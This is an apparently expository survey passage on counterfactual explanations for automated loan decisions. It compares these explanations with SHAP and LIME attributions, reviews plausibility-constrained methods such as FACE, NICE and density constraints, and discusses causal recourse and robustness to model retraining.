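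The paper proves that nearly all existing counterfactual methods, including DiCE and those of Wachter, Dandl and Dhurandhar, give credulous sufficient reasons. One reason to accept this weaker kind of explanation is that a stronger one may not exist. The paper proves that no method can always return an explanation, take it from the values already present, and guarantee that any replacement would change the decision. For the reader in the freezing weather, no explanation taken from those values has that guarantee. A credulous reason exists whenever the classifier has at least two possible outputs, though finding one can be NP-hard.

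In the lending example, "You would have been approved with an income of 1" is true under F if the applicant's savings stay at 0, but false if they fall to −0.5. Under G, an income of 0.5 is enough whatever her savings are. A standard counterfactual method would express both claims in the same way, so she couldn't tell that the second was much more robust.

*Axiomatic Foundations* argues that necessary reasons, when they exist, fit human preferences best, because people like short explanations and a single necessary reason can replace a list of possible changes. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from general research on explanation and doesn't test it on users. A loan applicant may also care more about which values would get her the loan than about which of her present values prevented it.

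### What a counterfactual adds to an attribution

Even a credulous reason contains information that an attribution usually lacks. When we used the whole population as SHAP's background, the refused applicant got scores of (0, 0). From the counterfactual (0.5, 0.5), she learns that the comparison is with approval, and that raising both income and savings by half a standard deviation would have been enough. Anyone who can query the model can easily check this by entering (0.5, 0.5) and seeing whether it approves. Checking a SHAP score requires the background data and many more queries.

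But a counterfactual may leave out features that matter. If the applicant hears only about (1, 0), she learns nothing about savings, even though F gives them as much weight as income. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but race may still have affected the decision if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law-school example, counterfactuals from the same model changed the race of black students but not of white students.

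The two kinds of explanation can also disagree about which features matter. Mothilal and Tan (2020), writing with Mahajan and Sharma in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They asked two questions about each feature:

- **Is it necessary?** They let the search change only that feature and counted how often it found a valid counterfactual.
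- **Is it sufficient?** They held that feature fixed, let the search change everything else, and measured how far the success rate fell. If the feature were enough to fix the output, the search would always fail.

"Necessary" is weaker here than in *Axiomatic Foundations*, since it requires only that some change to the feature alters the decision.

They ran the test on 200 random cases from each of three data sets, using both DiCE and Wachter's method to generate counterfactuals. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always changed the decision. The results on Adult-Income, which has 8 features, were similar but less extreme. On both data sets, sufficiency was close to zero, because the search could nearly always find another way to change the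 decision.

LendingClub was a partial exception. One of its 8 features is a loan grade that the lending company assigns from information such as the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP did in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, though the success rate fell quickly when the search had to find several. With DiCE, sufficiency stayed below 20% even on this dataset.

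I don't think these results show that LIME and SHAP ranked the features wrongly. Under F, the applicant could get the loan through income alone or savings alone, so each feature is fully necessary in this sense and neither is sufficient. SHAP's equal scores for them are still correct. The comparison with the remaining features is also uneven, because on German-Credit it sets one feature against 17 that can all change together. A yes/no feature is bound to do badly when the search has to find four or eight different counterfactuals, because it has only one other value. Mothilal and Tan found that higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, with one exception in LIME's ranking for Adult-Income.

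The results show that a feature's importance score is a poor guide to whether changing the feature would change a decision. Mothilal and Tan describe a model that outputs 1 when 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 is at least 0.5. For the input (1, 1), LIME and SHAP rank x1 far above x2. But the score is only 0.05 above the threshold, so reducing x2 to 0.49 also changes the output. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) suggests that in a robust explanation, the most important feature should ideally be both the most necessary and the most sufficient. This seems too demanding for a model that adds up many small contributions, where no single feature may be sufficient.

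Mothilal and Tan also used counterfactuals for attribution, scoring each feature by how often the counterfactuals changed it. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The scores also differed widely for a model that predicted hospital admission from more than 200 features. DiCE ranked triage information highest, LIME the patient's main complaint and SHAP demographic features.

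### When the counterfactual is itself off-distribution

Wachter's objective does not require x′ to resemble a real person. For example, the density formula for the lending data gives Q = 5.26 for the tied point (1, 0) and Q = 0.26 for the tied point (0.5, 0.5), so the first is exp(2.5), or about 12, times less likely. The gap widens rapidly as the applicant gets farther from approval. If the lender required a score of 2, the corresponding points would be (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the first would be about 22,000 times less likely. DiCE's preferred pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), consists of the two least likely tied points. To avoid such unlikely points, the search needs an addition such as a density constraint.

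A counterfactual search may be more sensitive than LIME to odd behaviour in the model. LIME fits an average trend, so a small region where the model behaves oddly may have little effect on it. A counterfactual search looks for the nearest point where the output changes. If a quirk of training has created such a point close to the applicant, in a region without data, the search is likely to find it.

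Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers look for these same places. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give it a different and usually wrong label. The DeepFool algorithm finds such examples by searching for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example a counterfactual by a different name, and note that many of the optimisation techniques for finding adversarial examples apply directly to counterfactuals.

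Extending F to more features shows why the changes can be invisible. Suppose a model adds up n standardised features and the total must rise by 1. The nearest solution in straight-line distance raises every feature by 1/n and lies 1/√n from the original. With two features, this is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71. With 10,000 pixels, each one changes by 0.0001 and the distance is 0.01. The image looks the same to a person, but the small changes all raise the total.

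The same mathematics describes counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks, but an explanation needs a change that people can notice and understand, whereas an attacker wants one that nobody notices. Wachter and colleagues criticise the standard work on adversarial examples for using distances that favour small changes to many features, and their own distance favours changes to a few. Sparse changes can still be adversarial, since attackers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that, for a counterfactual, coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close, and that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe the space of real images.

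Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, measured how realistic several methods' counterfactuals were for a logistic regression classifier on tabular data. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a smooth estimate of density, to real cases from the class each counterfactual was meant to reach, then calculated the counterfactual's log-likelihood under that estimate. A higher value means the counterfactual is more typical of that class, and values can be above zero because a density can exceed 1.

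| Data set | Columns after encoding | DiCE: features changed | DiCE: median log-likelihood | Wachter: features changed | Wachter: median log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 107 | 2.2 | −24,752 | 6 | 345 |
| Diabetes | 101 | 2.8 | −74,297 | 12 | 320 |
| German Credit | 59 | 2.8 | −53,909 | 6 | 52 |
| FICO | 23 | 3.3 | −20.1 | 23 | −10.9 |
| Headline | 17 | 2.8 | −12.8 | 12 | −4.6 |
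| MIMIC | 14 | 6.5 | −26.6 | 12 | −24.5 |

DiCE's counterfactuals were less likely than Wachter's on all six data sets, and extremely unlikely on the first three. Those three extreme figures are probably due as much to the density estimate, a Gaussian mixture, as to DiCE. The first three data sets expand the most when each category becomes its own yes/no column. A Gaussian mixture models such columns poorly and can give a tiny likelihood to a category that is merely rare. The figure for Adult may also be a copying mistake, because Sun and colleagues report the same value and margin of error for one of their own methods. The smaller differences on the other three data sets are easier to believe.

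Wachter's method did well on likelihood partly because its counterfactuals hardly differed from the original inputs. On all six data sets, the largest change to any numerical feature averaged about 0.01 standard deviations. On FICO, a data set of credit records, the method changed all 23 features by amounts of this size. Such small changes would reverse a decision only for someone already very close to the threshold, and the comparison doesn't include the number of counterfactuals that were valid. Even if they all were, a refused borrower would learn little from 23 changes too small to notice, and her counterfactual would look like an adversarial example despite its high likelihood.

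## How counterfactuals are kept on the data distribution

Wachter's objective doesn't favor counterfactuals that resemble real cases. Later methods require this resemblance, and they differ mainly in how they check for it. They may use an estimate of the data density, a chain of real cases, a single real case, or a generative model trained to produce realistic inputs.

### Approved regions with nobody in them

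In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measured how often a counterfactual search could end somewhere the data don't support. They call a counterfactual justified if it can be connected to a correctly classified training example by a continuous path along which the model's output doesn't change. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired output but there are no correctly classified training examples.

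For each test case, the procedure found the nearest correctly classified training example with the other label. It then sampled random points from a ball around the test case that just reached this example, kept the points with the other label, and linked any two that were close together. Points connected to the training example by a chain of links counted as justified. Before counting any other point as unjustified, the procedure widened the search to more distant training examples.

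| Data set and model | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 27% |

Laugel and colleagues also ran three counterfactual methods on the risky cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals they generated were justified. The lowest figure was 63%, on Iris, but it is hard to interpret because the average risk there was 0.05%, so hardly any Iris flower should have counted as a risky case.

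A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. Logistic regression and the two lending models never produce unjustified counterfactuals, because each has a single connected approved region. Under G, the person at (2, −2) is a justified approval because a straight line of approvals connects her to the real customer at (2, 2), but nobody in the data resembles her. Laugel's test detects counterfactuals in isolated approved regions. Ruling out people like her also requires a measure of data density.

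### A minimum density

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, still look for the closest counterfactual, but only among points with a density of at least δ. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the training examples of the desired class.
2. Choose δ. In their experiments, it was the median density of those examples.
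3. For each cluster, find the closest point that gets the desired output and has a density of at least δ under that cluster alone.
4. Return the closest of these points.

Taking one cluster at a time makes the problem easier. The points where a single Gaussian exceeds δ form an ellipsoid, which is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the model's approved region is also convex, as it is for a linear model, the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. A point that meets the density threshold under one cluster also meets it under the whole mixture, because the other clusters can only add density.

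In the lending example, the whole population forms one cluster and the constraint is an ellipse around (0, 0). The tighter the ellipse, the more it changes the refused applicant's counterfactual under G:

| Share of the population inside the ellipse | Closest approved point under G |
|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5, 0) |
| 30% | (0.5, 0.15) |
| 20% | (0.5, 0.26) |
| 12% | (0.5, 0.42) |
| 10% | none |

A loose constraint has no effect. A tighter one moves her counterfactual savings towards 0.45, the average for people with an income of 0.5, and a very tight one excludes every approved point. Under F, the counterfactual stays at (0.5, 0.5) as the ellipse shrinks, until the ellipse contains only about 12% of people. With a smaller ellipse, no counterfactual satisfies the constraint.

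Artelt and Hammer measure density within the desired class, which moves the counterfactual further from the cut-off. If we fit one Gaussian to the people whom G approves and set δ to their median density, the applicant's counterfactual is about (0.58, 0.37). Her income is now higher than G requires, so G no longer affects where the search stops. More generally, Artelt and Hammer prove that classifiers that make no mistakes on the data all have the same plausible counterfactuals, which we can find without using the classifiers. A weaker version only requires each classifier to classify correctly the case itself and the nearest sufficiently dense points of the other classes.

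They tested the constraint on five data sets. The results for softmax regression, a linear classifier, were as follows:

| Data set | Median log-density without constraint | With constraint | Median distance without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | −34.6 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Digits | −164.0 | −112.4 | 36.7 | 110.1 |
| Wine | −82.3 | −37.6 | 5.2 | 49.6 |
| Breast cancer | −46.5 | −27.0 | 33.3 | 81.5 |
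| House prices | −39.5 | −38.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

The constraint raised the density of the counterfactuals every time, but also increased their distance from the original inputs by a factor of two to ten. The distance grew partly because the threshold is strict. It is the median density of the desired class, so half of the real members of that class fall below it. Computation took longer, for example 70 milliseconds per case instead of 30. Without the constraint, most of the counterfactual digits that Artelt and Hammer inspected looked like adversarial examples, with the original digit still recognisable. With it, most looked like the requested digit, and a decision tree produced almost the same pictures as softmax regression, as the theorem predicts for accurate classifiers.

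The method depends on an accurate density estimate, which is hard to get in many dimensions. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) describes a method called DANCE that uses explicit relations between features instead. A relation can be linear, such as savings being about 0.9 times income, or a conditional probability, such as a zero chance that a man is pregnant. DANCE learns these relations from data or takes them from an expert, and penalises counterfactuals that violate them. An expert can read and correct the relations much more easily than a fitted density. But DANCE can't penalise an implausible combination of feature values that no relation covers.

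### A path through real people

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that a realistic destination is not enough. A lender might tell a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary. People with that salary exist, but he may have no way of becoming one of them without first improving his skills. FACE, short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, therefore looks for a route:

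1. Treat each training example as a point in a network and link any two that are less than a distance ε apart. Leave out impossible links, such as those that make a person younger.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by the negative logarithm of the density at its midpoint. Steps through thinly populated regions then cost more.
3. Mark as destinations the examples that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
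4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, to find the cheapest route from the applicant to a destination.

The result is a real person, along with the real people on the path to them. Suppose the lender's files include people at (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), both of whom F approves. Both are equally far from the refused applicant in Manhattan distance. When links are weighted using straight-line length and population density, the direct link from the applicant has a weight of 0.74 to the first person and 1.67 to the second, so FACE returns the first.

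FACE depends heavily on its settings. In experiments on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser ones gave a good counterfactual, and still looser ones gave a bad one. In one version, linking each point to 4 neighbours within a distance of 0.35 gave the good result, and linking it to 10 neighbours within 0.80 gave the bad one. Longer links can cross empty regions, and the density at a long link's midpoint is a poor guide to the density along the rest of it. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) proposes two stricter checks, which require either the minimum or the average density along a link to be high enough. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path.

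Poyiadzi and colleagues' only other test turned two handwritten zeros into eights, and they didn't measure plausibility, so their paper doesn't show how well FACE works. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also reports that a widely used implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of people. For 30,000 loan applicants, that is 900 million pairs. Its experiments therefore used FACE on only a fraction of the data, but having fewer people leaves larger gaps between them, which require longer links.

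### Starting from one real person

*NICE* needs only one real person, the closest training example that the model classifies correctly and places in a different class from the applicant. It copies this neighbour's values into the applicant's record, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. NICE always finds an answer, because copying every value reproduces the neighbour. The simplest version returns the neighbour without any copying.

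The other versions choose which value to copy next by one of three rewards:

- **sparse**: how far the model's output moves towards the desired class
- **close**: the same movement, divided by the added distance
- **plausible**: the same movement, multiplied by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error is a sign that the input is unrealistic.

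Copying one value at a time creates hybrids of two people. Suppose the customer at (2, 2) is the only approved person in the lender's files. Under F, the sparse version copies one value from her and stops at (2, 0) or (0, 2), because either value is enough for approval. These are the same very unlikely hybrids that SHAP used. The plausible version also stops at one of them, because the algorithm has to copy a value even though either one makes the reconstruction worse, and it stops as soon as the decision changes.

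Under G, the plausible version copies savings first and income second, and returns (2, 2). Copying income brings approval but worsens the reconstruction, so its reward is negative. Copying savings doesn't affect G's output, so its reward is zero, which is higher. The result is a real person, but the explanation includes her savings only because G ignores them.

### Searching a compressed space

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, use real examples as a guide without copying their values. They give the example of a house worth less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms might raise the model's valuation above that, but if nothing else changes, the house would still have the floor area of a cheaper one. Their method pulls the counterfactual towards typical members of the desired class:

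1. Use the encoder, the first half of an autoencoder, to compress the training examples into short lists of numbers, called encodings.
2. For each class, average the encodings of the members closest to the original input.
3. Choose the nearest average from a different class, and add the squared distance to it to an objective like Wachter's.

They call this average a prototype, although it is not a real data point. Without an encoder, they use a real example from the other class, chosen for being close to the input rather than for representing many others.

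On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the guide cut the average search time from 13.1 seconds to 3.1 over 1,500 searches per method. The counterfactuals also looked more like the desired digit. Van Looveren and Klaise measured this by training one autoencoder on the desired digit and another on the original, then dividing the first one's reconstruction error by the second's. The average ratio fell from 1.56 to 1.16, but a ratio above 1 means that the autoencoder for the original digit still reconstructed the counterfactuals better. On breast-cancer data, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94. The guided counterfactuals were less sparse in both experiments.

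Van Looveren and Klaise could even remove the term that rewards a change of output. The training examples then determine the direction of the search, and the model is used only to label those examples and determine when to stop. Removing the term is useful when the model's gradient is unavailable, because estimating that gradient for one small MNIST image takes 1,568 runs of the model at every step. Artelt and Hammer object that the method doesn't guarantee a plausible or valid result and that it needs extensive tuning.

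Other methods search only among the encodings. They change the applicant's encoding, turn it back into an ordinary input with the decoder (the autoencoder's second half), and check whether the model approves. How realistic the results are depends on how reliably the decoder produces realistic inputs.

A very small autoencoder for the lending data might compress each person to a single number z and decode it as (z, z), because income and savings are strongly correlated. The refused applicant's encoding is 0, and the first approved point is (0.5, 0.5) under both F and G. The search can't show how the models differ, because the decoder never changes one feature without the other. Compression alone can also change a decision. G refuses a person at (0, 1.2), but this autoencoder would rebuild her as (0.6, 0.6), which G approves. Before trusting the result, we would need to check that the autoencoder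 rebuilds the original person accurately.

For images, some recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To explain why a classifier labelled a face as not smiling, such a method adds noise to the photograph, then removes it in many small steps, nudging the picture at each step to raise the classifier's score for "smiling". Removing noise tends to erase the faint pixel patterns of an adversarial example, so a visible smile is more likely to survive. The amount of noise plays a similar role to the distance penalty. Too little hardly changes the picture, and too much may turn it into another person's face. *FlowCF* (2026) uses flow matching, a related technique, for tables that mix numbers and categories.

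*PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) criticises methods based on one common kind of autoencoder for giving only inexact likelihoods. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can calculate an input's likelihood exactly. It also reverses Artelt and Hammer's problem, looking for the most likely approved input within a limited distance instead of the closest input with enough density. Solving this separately for each applicant would be slow, so PAR trains a second network to produce the answer directly. Penalties during training teach that network validity and closeness but don't guarantee either for a particular applicant, so PAR ends with a local search to refine the result.

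A developer who can retrain the model can also train it to make its counterfactuals more plausible, as in *Counterfactual Training* (2026). This reduced a measure of implausibility by about 6% on MNIST, almost 60% on another data set, and around 10% on three real-world tabular data sets. The effect was not significant on two other tabular data sets, including Adult.

### Plausible counterfactuals for the two lending models

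All four approaches are designed to keep the search near real data. In the lending example, we can do this exactly by finding the approved point with the highest density in the population.

| Counterfactual for the refused applicant | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approved point | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Most likely approved point | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.45) |

The constraint hardly matters for this applicant because she is close to the cut-off. The point (0.5, 0.45) is only 1.7 times as likely as (0.5, 0). If G required a score of 4, the corresponding points would be (2, 1.8) and (2, 0), and the first would be about 5,000 times as likely as the second.

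Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible removes most of their dependence on how the model behaves off the data distribution. The deceptive model computed 2·x1 for realistic inputs and 2·x2 for all others, which led SHAP to attribute everything to savings. If (0.5, 0.45) counts as realistic, a search restricted to realistic inputs returns that point for both the deceptive model and G. This is the correct result because the two models treat ordinary applicants identically.

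The *NICE* experiments give some evidence of the same effect. They tested whether counterfactuals for a neural network would also get the desired output from a random forest trained on the same data. The random forest gave that output for 94% of the real neighbours but only 68% of the sparse hybrids. Some of the difference comes from NICE's rule that the neighbour must be correctly classified, since a method that used the nearest real example without this rule scored 86%.

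But the plausible counterfactual for G's applicant also includes higher savings, which G ignores. This happens because income and savings are correlated, which is also why conditional Shapley values gave savings a positive score under G. The applicant can't tell from (0.5, 0.45) which of the two changes G requires. She could find out by undoing each change and rerunning the model, but this would lead her back to (0.5, 0), the less plausible point. Giving her both points would therefore be more informative, since (0.5, 0) shows what G requires and (0.5, 0.45) shows how much an approved person with that income has usually saved.

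The comparison also shows that protection against off-distribution inputs comes from a constraint, not from the explanation being contrastive. Both rows of the table explain why the outcome was refusal rather than approval, but only the second has a constraint that guards against unrealistic inputs. ManifoldShap gives an attribution similar protection by discarding unrealistic inputs.

### The price in distance, sparsity and time

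The *NICE* paper compares ten algorithms on 40 data sets, using 160,000 explanations. It ranks the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 on each property. The average results for explaining a neural network include the following:

| Method | Cases with a valid counterfactual | Average time | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, real neighbour | 100% | 0.004 s | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
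| NICE, sparse | 100% | 0.015 s | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| NICE, plausible | 100% | 0.08 s | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 77% | 19 s | 5.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| DiCE | 70% | 131 s | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

Among the versions of NICE, the most plausible counterfactuals were the farthest from the original input and changed the most features. Returning the real neighbour was also the fastest method, so plausible counterfactuals don't have to take longer to compute if the applicant can accept a distant example.

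The comparison with the other two methods is less fair. In the paper's experiments, they had no access to the model's gradients, which explains much of their slowness. A method also received the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual. If that rank was 10, Van Looveren and Klaise's method had an average plausibility rank of about 4.6 when it succeeded.

*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) found the same trade-off between plausibility and distance when it compared a new method with two others, Glacier and M-CELS. On a set of heart recordings, all of the new method's counterfactuals were valid, as were 97% of M-CELS's. The new method changed the recordings about six times as much as M-CELS did, but its implausibility score was about 19 times lower. That score uses dynamic time warping, which compares curves while allowing for shifts in timing. The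 new method's advantage was much smaller on a different plausibility measure, where it scored 1.000 and M-CELS scored 0.879.

Differences in set-up make such results hard to combine. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) argue that rankings are unstable because studies use different models, data splits and metrics. Their benchmark runs 14 methods on 18 data sets under the same conditions. They report perfect validity for most of the methods that explain single cases, a group that includes DiCE and Van Looveren and Klaise's method, but in the *NICE* experiments those two often failed.

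The way average distance is calculated can favour one method over another. *FlowCF* averages distance and sparsity over valid counterfactuals only, which is reasonable because an invalid one explains nothing. But a method that finds valid counterfactuals only for applicants just below the cut-off would then score better on distance than one that also finds them for applicants far below it. Average distances are therefore comparable only between methods that succeed on roughly the same cases.

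## What a counterfactual can promise the person who receives it

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what she can do to get it. Recourse means the actions a person could take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, the psychologist Ruth Byrne argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to reach a better outcome.

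Attribution scores don't provide this. With the approved customer at (2, 2) as the background, SHAP gave the applicant −2 for income and −2 for savings under F. These scores split the four-point gap between her and that customer, but she needs only one more point for approval, and neither score shows where the cut-off is.

US credit law has a similar gap. Lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official guidance suggests for choosing these reasons. The first selects the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants. Our applicant is exactly average on both features, so this method yields no reasons. The second compares her with people who scored at or slightly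 above the pass mark. Under F, those people average about (0.5, 0.5), so both features count against her equally. The lender may still write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", so a reason need not include a direction or an amount.

### Three claims in one sentence

A counterfactual does include an amount. But a person who hears "You would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000" may take it to mean any of three things:

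- The model would have approved the same application with that income.
- She can raise her income to £45,000.
- If she does so and applies again, the lender will approve her.

A counterfactual search checks only that the model would have approved the altered application. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), explanations and recommendations require different levels of causal knowledge.

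Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that people make when they treat such an explanation as advice:

- A change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world.
- The training data are enough to show how much of one feature is equivalent to a given amount of another.
- The decision can be separated from the rest of the person's life.
- The model is stable over time, has only two possible outcomes, and is monotonic, meaning that moving a feature in the recommended direction never hurts.

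### Actions with side effects

In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and the lender tells a man that he needs a higher income. If he changes jobs to earn more, his length of employment restarts at zero, and the lender might refuse him even at the recommended income. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows too, so a smaller raise than the lender recommended may be enough. The explanation may not have told him that length of employment matters.

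Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case in which the advice asks for too much. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. A standard search tells her to reach a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. We can then predict the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

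1. Work out the part of her balance that her salary doesn't explain, which is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate her balance, which is now 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the lender approves her. Karimi and colleagues' method therefore looks for the action that requires the least effort to get approval, taking its side effects into account, instead of the closest approved point.

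Karimi and colleagues also tested their causal method on German credit records. A standard search recommended that a 32-year-old man wait six years before borrowing $1,938. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. For 50 refused applicants, following the standard advice took an average of 39% more effort than following the causal advice with a logistic regression model, and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures are weak evidence about real borrowers, because Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations with linear regression and then treated them as true, and they prove that under known equations the action requiring the least effort never takes more effort than the standard advice.

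Causal advice also has to be limited to what people can act on. People can't change their race, and they can change their credit score only indirectly, through things such as salary and savings, but they can pay money directly into a bank account. The plausibility constraints in the previous section don't make this distinction. They allow a higher credit score because plenty of real people have one, even though the applicant can't raise it directly.

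Getting the causes wrong can make the advice fail. If the correlation of 0.9 in the lending example arises because income causes savings, an applicant at (0, 0) who raises her income by 0.53 will also gain about 0.47 in savings, and F will approve her. If family wealth causes both, the same raise leaves her savings at 0 and her score at 0.53, and F will refuse her again, even though the lender's data look identical in both cases.

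Experiments could tell these two cases apart, but they can't always show what an action will do for a particular person. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever data they collect. For example, suppose half of all people save regularly, and a randomised experiment finds that half of those who get a raise also save regularly. The raise may have changed nobody's habits, or it may have made every saver stop and everyone else start. Both possibilities fit the experiment, but they imply opposite predictions for an applicant who doesn't save.

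One solution is to aim for a high probability of approval. A first method averages over many equations that fit the data, and requires the expected output to exceed the cut-off by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. A second makes no assumptions about the form of the equations, and estimates the action's average effect on people who match the recipient on the features it does not affect. Both were tested on simulated loan data with seven features, for which the true equations were known. In these tests, "cost" means the size of the recommended change, as a percentage of each feature's range.

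| Causal equations used | Logistic regression: advice worked | Cost | Random forest: advice worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 15.2 |
| One linear estimate | 19% | 15.4 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 100% | 17.9 |

With logistic regression, raising the success rate from 19% to 100% took about 17% more effort, which seems worthwhile. The 19% probably overstates the linear estimate's error, because that method aims exactly at the cut-off and a slightly optimistic prediction leaves the person just short. Every method also had the correct diagram of which features affect which, with no hidden common causes. A lender whose data left out family wealth would not have that advantage.

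### The model she comes back to

By the time an applicant has spent a year raising her income, the lender may be using a different model. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession. Barocas and colleagues note that explanations could also make retraining necessary if enough borrowers change their behaviour in response.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which looks for a counterfactual that stays valid when the model's parameters shift by up to a chosen amount. Suppose retraining could change each of F's weights by up to 0.2. The worst case for the applicant is 0.8·x1 + 0.8·x2, so she needs to reach (0.625, 0.625) instead of (0.5, 0.5). If the weights could change by 0.5, she would need (1, 1), twice the original effort. The paper found the same pattern on German credit records and small-business loans, where ROAR's counterfactuals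 stayed valid on the changed models but took more effort to reach as the allowed shift grew.

Estimates of that cost vary. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that cost can rise significantly as validity after retraining approaches 100%, though its own algorithm often achieved higher validity than ROAR at a lower cost. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR changed at least half of the features, at up to 30 times the distance of the paper's own method, but that method addresses a different problem, which is people carrying out the advice imprecisely. *RecourseBench* (2026) reproduced 36 of 72 published ROAR figures to within its 15% threshold for agreement. Validity generally matched, but cost often didn't. The finding that robustness raises cost is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much.

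*ElliCE* (2026) aims for counterfactuals that work for every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. These models form the Rashomon set, which ElliCE approximates with an ellipsoid. F and G could both belong to it. Only F approves the point (0, 1), so a lender that switched to G would refuse an applicant who had followed advice to move there. Both models approve (0.5, 0.5).

These methods don't specifically address changes that recourse itself causes. Suppose many people learn that G requires a higher income and find ways to report one without becoming more likely to repay. Income then predicts repayment less well, and the retrained model may require an even higher income. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a requirement that if an action gets a person approved by the original model, the model retrained on the people who acted must also approve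 her, no matter how many people acted.

Under ROAR and ElliCE, the applicant has to make a larger change so that the lender can stay free to retrain. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes that the lender share this burden, since many models can fit the data about equally well. For example, a lender that found F and G equally accurate could choose the one that kept more of its past advice valid.

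According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes would get her loan even if the model had changed in the meantime. This would remove the applicant's risk from retraining, but the lender would have to make some loans that its current model would refuse. An expiry date on the promise would limit the number of such loans.

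### Who chooses among the near counterfactuals

Under F, every split of the increase between income and savings has the same Manhattan distance, so somebody has to choose which one to show the applicant.

The scale of the features often determines this choice without anyone noticing. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders with different training data. The first treats $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year of employment, while the second uses $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The extra income counts as 1.6 years for the first lender, so the closest counterfactual is to stay in the job, but it counts as only 0.8 years for the second, so the closest counterfactual is to earn more. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

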